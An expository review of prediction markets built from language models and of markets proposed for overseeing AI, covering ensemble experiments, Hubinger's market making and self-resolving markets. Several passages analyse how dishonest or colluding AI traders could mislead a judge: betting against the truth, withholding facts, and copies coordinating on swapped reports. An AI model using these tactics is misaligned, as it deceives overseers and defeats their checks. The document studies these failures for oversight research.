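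Adrian Barbu and Nathan Lay built artificial prediction markets for classification in 2012. Their traders could be whole classifiers or single branches of decision trees that bet only on the cases they covered. Training moved money between the traders according to how well they predicted labelled examples. These markets often beat random forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees. In a test of lymph node detection in medical scans, a market raised an existing system's detection rate from 79.6% to 81.2% at three false alarms per scan. The gain is small, and a detection rate doesn't show whether the prices were calibrated.

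### Language models that bet for influence

Luo and colleagues had language models bet for weight in an average. Their study is a more direct test because they reported calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence and how often it is right, after grouping its answers by confidence.

In one experiment, four copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, but only one copy was given the relevant abstract. The plain average of their answers was right 71.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 2.3 percentage points. Weighting the copies by their wagers raised accuracy to 87.0%, close to the 87.6% of a copy that was always given the abstract, but it also raised the calibration error to 9.8 points. A user who looked only at calibration would choose the plain average, which discards most of the information the abstract provides.

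Luo and colleagues also combined four different models, using the wagers as weights in both a linear and a logarithmic pool. They tested the pools on medical exam questions (MedMCQA), general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and the questions about research papers (PubMedQA).

| | Accuracy, linear pool | Accuracy, log pool | Calibration error, linear pool | Calibration error, log pool |
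|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 81.2% | 80.3% | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 87.4% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.9% | 90.7% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| PubMedQA, one model sees the abstract | 82.1% | 81.6% | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| PubMedQA, another sees an irrelevant one | 81.2% | 78.8% | 11.9 | 4.1 |

The logarithmic pool was better calibrated than the linear pool in every test, usually with about the same accuracy. One would expect this if the linear pool were underconfident, although calibration error doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. Adding a calibration step to the linear pool increased its calibration error on the first three tests, to between 8 and 11 points. Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem explains this increase, since calibrating the individual models would remove the overconfidence that averaging had been offsetting.

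A model's confidence can be a poor guide to how much weight its forecast should get. Luo and colleagues built an artificial forecasting test in which new evidence often moves the correct forecast closer to even odds, so the informed model is less confident than the others. With four copies of a model, one of them informed, the plain average of their forecasts had a relative entropy of 0.26 from the correct probabilities. Weighting the copies by confidence raised this to 0.61, and weighting them by learned wagers lowered it to 0.02.

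### A model crowd against a human market

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models for the probabilities of 254 statements taken from questions on Manifold. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none could search the internet. Many of the questions had been settled before some of the models finished training, so those models might have remembered the answers. Douven therefore compared ways of combining the models' forecasts using 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended.

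| | Brier score | Chance of ranking a true statement above a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.313 | 50% |
| Neural network trained on past forecasts | 0.264 | 66% |
| Logistic regression trained on past forecasts | 0.241 | 63% |

Of the 94 statements, 44 were true, so a forecaster who said 47% every time would have scored 0.249. The plain average did much worse, and by Murphy's decomposition its reliability penalty must have been at least 0.064, equivalent to a typical error of 25 percentage points or more. The median did worse than the plain average, and the logarithmic pool did worse still, which suggests that the models were overconfident and often wrong together. Extremising the average, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%, would have worsened its score.

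Both trained methods beat every individual model, which Douven attributes to differences between the models' errors. The logistic regression gave more weight to models whose errors were less like the others', regardless of their accuracy, and nine of the 15 models got negative weights. Only the logistic regression beat the constant forecast of 47%, and not by much. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding extreme forecasts. Douven found a simple formula that scored 0.243 using only the difference between two models' forecasts, and its own forecasts always stay between 27% and 73%. Still, the better rankings show that the trained methods extracted some information.

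The human market was far more accurate. On the original 208 questions, the models' average scored 0.266 and the Manifold price scored 0.132. The price was taken in August 2025, when the last model's training data ended. This is a little unfair to the models, because most of the questions had been settled by then and the market's last price often reflected the answer. Four models had training data that ended in September 2024, when only 27 of the questions had been settled. At that date the market scored 0.204, and the four models scored between 0.328 and 0.389.

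In an earlier study, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. Douven points out that those people each forecast at a single time, while Manifold's traders could respond to news and to one another. Models that can search and trade repeatedly might close some of the gap.

### Play money as a sign of confidence

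A language model's bets might reveal more than its yes-or-no answers. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three other models predicted which answers would be right. In one of two conditions, the predicting models also bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins. They learned the results after every 25 questions.

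Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. The size of the bets was more informative.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

These stakes rank the predictions by reliability, but they aren't probabilities. A tiny stake at even odds suggests the bettor thinks the chance is barely above 50%, yet the smallest bets were right 74% of the time. Converting stakes into calibrated forecasts would require a record like this table.

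Part of the pattern may also come from the order of the rounds. Later bets could be larger because the average bankroll had more than quadrupled by the start of the last round. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same period as the models learned which answerers were weak. Four of the six answerers were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were usually wrong. Always betting on the four and against the two would have been correct 86% of the time, so the bettors didn't need to know much about individual questions.

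### Ten copies of one model

A market of language models gains little from extra traders if they all make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one right and one wrong answer. Ten copies traded in random order for three rounds per question through an LMSR market maker. Each started with $100 and carried its winnings from question to question over 50 questions. A copy bet only if its confidence c was above the price p of its chosen answer, and then spent a fraction c − p of its wealth.

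For each copy, Begin and colleagues recorded a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. The correlation between two honest copies' records averaged 0.70. To convert this into a number of independent forecasters, let each of N forecasters' errors have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then:

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With K independent forecasters it would be σ²/K. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

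K = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For ten copies with a correlation ρ of 0.70, K is about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because K cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. In the experiment, markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right between 66% and 70% of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. The average for ten honest copies varied between 67.6% and 70.4% across sets of runs, so the market was no better than a single copy and probably no worse.

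Forecasters who think differently can still make correlated errors, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and every forecaster has a 5% chance of error on each easy question and a 50% chance on each hard one. Even if their errors on any given question are independent, the correlation over the whole test is about 0.25. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between models from different families. Question difficulty and similar training data could each explain part of that.

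A comparison of copies of the same model before and after preference training suggests that this training causes much of the correlation between copies. Preference training teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models prefer.

| | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
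| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model was close to guessing before preference training, so its low correlation at that stage may be mostly noise. The Tulu results are stronger evidence that preference training makes copies of a model err together. But two copies differ only through the randomness in how each picks its words, so any training that makes a model more consistent will raise this correlation. Reducing that randomness in Llama also raised the correlation, from 0.54 to 0.85. The comparison doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. Accuracy also improved, so a designer might reasonably prefer the trained copies and look for diversity elsewhere.

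Using different model families helped most. At a correlation of 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving ten Llama copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Copies of one model can also outweigh other traders. If ten copies and one independent heuristic start with equal wealth in a Kelly market, the copies begin with 91% of the weight, and the market's log loss can exceed the heuristic's by up to ln 11, or 2.4. Giving each model family an equal share of the starting money would reduce that limit to ln 2, or 0.69.

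### Markets and debate with dishonest agents

Begin and colleagues also told some of the copies to work out the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read one another's arguments before giving a final answer.

| Honest and dishonest agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
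| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate worked better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, but worse when most were dishonest. One likely reason is that a dishonest trader loses money and can bet less on later questions, while a dishonest debater can argue just as forcefully every time. But the market was never more accurate than a single honest copy, so a user who could identify one would do better to ask it directly.

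In another test, the experimenters had dishonest traders skip a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 65 cents. This rule made them decline almost half of their bets. With two honest and eight dishonest agents, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as the market deterring attackers, but an attacker that cared more about misleading the market than about saving money would have no reason to follow the rule.

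These results measure how often the market favoured the right answer, not whether its prices were calibrated. The prices were probably too confident, because the copies usually claimed 90% to 100% confidence, however accurate they were. If ten copies with $100 each all chose the same answer with 95% confidence, they would push the price from 50 cents to about 90 cents in one round of trading, under the study's betting rule and its market maker's setting of b = 100. A single copy gets about 70% of these questions right.

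## Can a market oversee an AI whose answers cannot be checked?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on contracts that eventually settle. But people who oversee an AI that knows more than they do often have no outcome to settle a contract on. Suppose an AI writes a program a million lines long, and a company wants to know whether it contains a backdoor (a hidden way for outsiders to take control). If nobody can find a backdoor, a contract on whether one exists cannot settle.

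Questions that are merely expensive to check are easier to handle. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a payment rule that rewards honest forecasts still does so when the chance of a check is small. A company with 1,000 programs could let AI systems trade on all of them, pay auditors to inspect ten at random after trading closes, and refund the bets on the rest. The 1% chance of inspection shrinks every expected profit and loss by the same factor, so honest bets remain the best.

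Random audits don't help if even the best auditors would miss the backdoor. They also fail if the outcome makes the payment worthless. In one of Lehmann's examples, a firm asks someone how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter, but can pay for the forecast only if it survives. The forecaster does best by answering zero, whatever the true risk. A contract on whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe has the same problem.

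Several researchers have therefore designed markets that settle on an opinion, either a human judge's or a later trader's.

### Predicting what a judge will believe

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models together. One is a predictor, which acts as the market maker, and the other is a trader. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. The predictor states the probability that a human judge will answer yes at the end.
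2. The trader, which can also question the predictor, writes an argument that moves this probability as far as possible in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the probability stops changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

At every step, the predictor's penalty is its expected log loss, calculated as if the judge's final probability were the true one. The trader's reward is the size of the move it caused. After training, the user discards the trader and questions only the predictor.

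Here is a made-up run on the question "Is this program free of backdoors?", in which the judge ends at 75%.

| Trader's argument | Prediction | Trader's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | | 0.57 |
| One function sends data to an unknown address | 30% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| The program never uses that function | 75% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The predictor lost the most when it accepted the first argument without allowing for a reply. With more training, it should learn to anticipate the reply and keep its estimate near 75% from the start, so the trader could no longer profit from any argument.

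Hubinger compares the trader to someone who can change the event they are betting on. Suppose a contract on "yes" costs 60 cents and the trader has $60. If it has an argument that would raise the judge's probability to 90%, it can buy 100 contracts, which will be worth $90 once the judge hears the argument. If it has an argument that would lower the probability to 20%, it can buy 150 of the opposite contracts at 40 cents, which will be worth $120. If the price stays stable with such a trader in the market, no available argument can move the judge away from it. The price is then the probability the judge would reach after hearing everything relevant, even if nobody has yet presented the arguments.

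Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has a similar aim. Hubinger thinks market making might get closer to the judge's considered opinion because it covers every potentially convincing position, not just the two that debaters choose.

The trader must care only about its reward for the current step. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would fail because the liar could collect more money by splitting the information into tiny pieces. Hubinger proposes having the judge, assisted by the predictor, estimate whether either model is planning ahead, and penalising models that seem to be. He expects it to be easier to detect whether a model plans at all than how far ahead it plans, but called it "still pretty unknown" whether such training would work.

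### Calibrated to the judge

The predictor learns to forecast the judge, so its probabilities are calibrated to the judge's final beliefs, which may be false. Suppose that after hearing every argument, the judge is certain about every program but right about only 80% of them. A predictor that forecasts the judge perfectly will give each program 100% or 0%, but its 100% forecasts will be true only about 80% of the time.

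If the judge had said 80% and 20% instead, the predictor would have learned those numbers and been calibrated to the truth as well. In general, the judge's average error at each price carries over to the predictor. Correctors can't remove this error because they would need the true answers to profit. A designer could measure it on questions with known answers, but the judge may be easier to fool on harder ones.

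Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones. He suggests saving a copy of the trader with each argument, so that the next trader can question the copy and expose a lie. Exposing the lie should return the prediction to where it was before, which earns the next trader a large reward. The predictor would then learn that lies don't affect the judge's final answer. This works only for lies that the next trader can find and explain to the judge.

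### How hard a question could it answer?

One commenter on the proposal objected that a judge can rely only on arguments it can check in full. Suppose the judge must find the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, the two sides can state the sum of each half of the list, pick a half they disagree on, and repeat until they reach a single number, which takes about ten steps. In market making, the trader seems to need about 1,000 arguments, one for each addition.

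Hubinger replied that the trader's arguments could cite the predictor's other answers. The trader could argue, for example, that "the predictor gives 2,300 for the first half and 2,700 for the second, so the total is 5,000." The judge accepts only arguments of this form, or a direct look at a one-number list. If the predictor is wrong about a one-number list, the trader can profit by showing the number. Once those answers are right, the trader can profit from any wrong answer about two numbers, then about four, and so on. The only predictions it can't profit from are the correct ones, so a single step is enough.

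In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger generalised this argument. He assumed that the judge can solve any problem whose solution time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, that training is perfect and that the models have unlimited ability. He then asked which problems the judge could trust the models to answer correctly. The table uses the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) and adds his result for pointers, which are short references to text too long for the judge to read.

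| Proposal | Class | Problems that a computer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | with memory that grows as a power of the problem's length |
| Market making | EXP | in time that grows exponentially |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | in exponential time, if someone supplies a solution to check |
| Market making with pointers | R | in any finite time |

These are lower limits on what each method could achieve, so they don't prove that market making is better than debate. They also assume that training has succeeded. A commenter argued that no physical machine can solve problems this hard, so no real model can behave as the proofs require, and safety arguments based on such behaviour may not apply to the models people build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what an ideal model would do, as it is for other learning algorithms.

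The strategy also requires the judge to trust answers it can't check, and early in training many of them will be wrong. Two errors can support each other. The trader might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. Splitting a list in half avoids such circles because each argument relies on answers about shorter lists. The simpler cases are much less clear for a question such as whether a research plan is safe.

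### Would training settle on the truth?

Another example from the comments, with numbers added here, shows how the best prediction can differ from the true answer even when the predictor has that answer. Suppose 60 of 100 coins show heads. The judge sees one coin per argument and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the trader shows ten coins at random, the judge's final answer will be 51 on average. The best prediction is therefore 51, though both models have the correct answer of 60.

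If there were time to show every coin, the predictor could say 60 from the start, and the trader would earn nothing. The commenter argued that the trader could do better by staying silent at random, so that the predictor never knew which coins the judge would see. Hubinger answered that such a trader considers how its habits affect what the predictor learns, which a properly short-sighted trader would not do. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce such a short-sighted trader, and guessed that the predictor would not converge on the truth.

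A stable prediction can also be a bad sign. One reader imagined an argument that makes the judge run out of the room, so that the judge never reads a later argument that could change the prediction. Another asked what would happen with questions that take far longer to think through than any in training, as the question of whether liberal democracy is a good idea might have for an educated person in 1690. Hubinger said he couldn't predict the result, because it depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows.

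### An experiment with one model in both roles

In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues tried a simplified version of market making on 16 language models. They credit the proposal to Cameron Holmes, but Hubinger proposed it. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes wrote a toy version without the training steps.

In each run, the same model played both the market maker and the trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader was then told to write a one-sentence argument that would shift the probability as much as possible, without making up information. The run ended after ten predictions, or sooner if the last three were within 20 percentage points of one another. This early-stopping rule is loose, because predictions of 42%, 50% and 58% count as settled even though the answer has changed from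 no to yes.

The questions came from five test sets with known answers: TruthfulQA, Scruples (everyday moral dilemmas), CommonsenseQA 2.0 (general knowledge and reasoning), and the commonsense and justice parts of ETHICS. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the market maker's first answer to its last.

| | GPT models (5) | Qwen3 models (7) | Llama 3 models (4) |
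|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, commonsense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

(Gho and colleagues give −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but their own figures for the five models average −0.3.)

Gains varied widely around these averages. The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters gained 20 points on justice, and the largest Llama model gained 17 on TruthfulQA, which accounts for most of the Llama models' average gain on that test set. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test set, though never by more than 3.5 points. OpenAI's two open-weight models each lost accuracy on four of the five test sets. Gho and colleagues suggest that mid-sized models gain most because they can follow the arguments but are still uncertain enough to change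 their answers.

The experiment is a weak test of Hubinger's proposal because it involved no training. The trader followed an instruction to move the prediction but earned no reward for doing so, and the market maker had no practice at anticipating arguments. There was also no separate judge, so the market maker revised its own opinion instead of predicting a judge's. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question several times. Having the same model reconsider its answer the same number of times without a trader would test this.

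Gho and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, although each run produced the probabilities needed to calculate it. They also assumed that both roles acted in good faith, an assumption that an overseer of a possibly deceptive AI can't make. They report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, but in the later study with ten Llama copies, debate did better unless most of the agents were dishonest.

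### Paying for half the truth

A trader paid for changing someone's mind may profit by withholding information. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) show this with a judge who gives an event a 10% chance. One fact raises the judge's probability to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. In the backdoor case, the first fact might be that the program sends data to an unknown address, and the second that it does so only during testing.

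Suppose an AI knows both facts, and the judge pays for information as soon as it arrives. The payment is the improvement in expected log score from the old forecast to the new one, calculated with the judge's new probability. This equals the relative entropy, measured in nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural):

first fact alone: 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31

both facts: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04

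The AI earns seven times as much by hiding the second fact. Letting the judge inspect the information before paying doesn't help, because the first fact is true and justifies 40% on its own.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's repair is to delay the payments. After the first AI has spoken, a second copy with the same knowledge may add something, then a third, until no copy expects to gain by speaking. The judge then calculates every payment using the final probability. If the first copy reveals only the first fact and the second copy adds the other, the payments are:

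first copy: 0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.05

second copy: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.09

The first copy now loses by telling half the truth and would earn 0.04 by telling all of it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably correct, and the later copies stay silent. They describe the mechanism as generalising market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. The number of copies must be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward.

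Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that the truth may still not come out if it is expensive to defend. Suppose the judge prefers option A, but option B is better by one unit of value. A cheap argument favours B, a cheap reply seems to refute it, and answering that reply costs 100 units. No copy will pay 100 to gain 1, so the first copy expects to lose the exchange and doesn't mention B. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the judge's loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not proved it. Such a limit might not be very reassuring if a sound argument took a thousand pages to defend.

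The model also assumes that the judge draws the correct conclusion from the available information. A judge swayed by bad arguments would calculate the wrong payments, no matter how many copies had spoken.

They also designed a version for buyers of information, who normally can't tell what it is worth without seeing it. A language model inspects the offers for the buyer and can buy further information to help it choose. In their example, a buyer is choosing between legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that raw legumes are toxic, and another that boiling removes the toxin. If the second fact were used only to evaluate the first, the buyer might avoid legumes and eat the less healthy rice. Their protocol therefore makes all the purchased information available for the final decision. They prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer can't expect to do better with any other method that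 uses only purchased information. They have built a server that runs this market, but report no test of whether it improves decisions.

### Settling on the last forecast

A market can do without the judge and pay traders for agreeing with one another, but then traders have little reason to report anything that only they know. Lehmann describes a game in which two players see the same picture and earn a reward if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

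*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays each trader according to the forecast of someone who has seen much more evidence. Traders arrive one at a time, each with some private information, and see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it is 80%, each "yes" contract pays 80 cents and each "no" contract pays 20 cents. The final few traders receive a flat fee instead, but nobody knows in advance who they will be.

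For example, suppose a trader moves an LMSR market with b = 100 from 50% to 70%. If the last forecast is 80%, the trader's profit is:

100 × [0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5)] = $16.70

If the last forecast is 30%, the trader loses $25.66. The operator's possible loss on these trades has a fixed limit, as in an ordinary LMSR market.

The trader wants its report to be close to the last forecast, but the report can also influence that forecast. By overstating the evidence, the trader might make the last forecaster more confident, and confident agreement is rewarded more than uncertain agreement. If the last forecaster couldn't see the report, the trader would instead shade it towards the starting probability, because that is the only information the last forecaster is sure to share.

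Srinivasan and colleagues show that a trader's incentive to mislead fades as more traders with independent information come between it and the last forecast. If each trader's information points to the right answer 80% of the time, their formula shows that 21 later traders are enough to keep a trader's expectation of the last forecast within one percentage point of its honest belief, whatever it reports. If the information is right only 60% of the time, the formula requires 149. A designer who wanted 100 scored traders and 21 with flat fees could close the market with probability 1/121 after each forecast. Each trader would then have an 84% chance of being scored.

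With enough later traders, honest reporting is an equilibrium. The proof assumes that:

- the traders are rational, indifferent to risk and start from the same beliefs;
- their pieces of information are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed;
- every trader's information is at least somewhat informative, and none of it is conclusive.

An overseer who used copies of one AI as traders would probably violate the independence condition, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy overlooks the same backdoor, the last forecast will not account for it, and the market will reward the traders who moved the price in the wrong direction.

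Honesty is one of several equilibria. If every trader repeats the same number, nobody can gain by reporting anything else, although everyone scored after the first trader earns nothing. Traders could also all swap yes and no, reporting 30% when they believe 70%. This pays exactly as much as honesty, so nobody can tell from the payments which of the two traders are doing. In a variant that scores each trader against someone a fixed, even number of places later, traders could alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this.

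Srinivasan and colleagues consider the swap very unlikely, since the traders would have to coordinate on it. That judgment is reasonable for unrelated traders, but less so for copies of one model trained on the same payments. Occasional audits would help, because a trader that swapped its answers would lose money whenever an auditor found the truth.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, and existing evidence on related methods is thin. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers without checking them and concluded that none is ready for use in science, policy or business. One problem is that people often can't understand how their answers affect their pay. In 2021, a group including Ezra Karger reported a more encouraging experiment in which 1,284 people made ten forecasts each. Those paid for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters" were significantly more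 accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. But the superforecasters' own pay depended on what happened, so the experiment still relied partly on outcomes.
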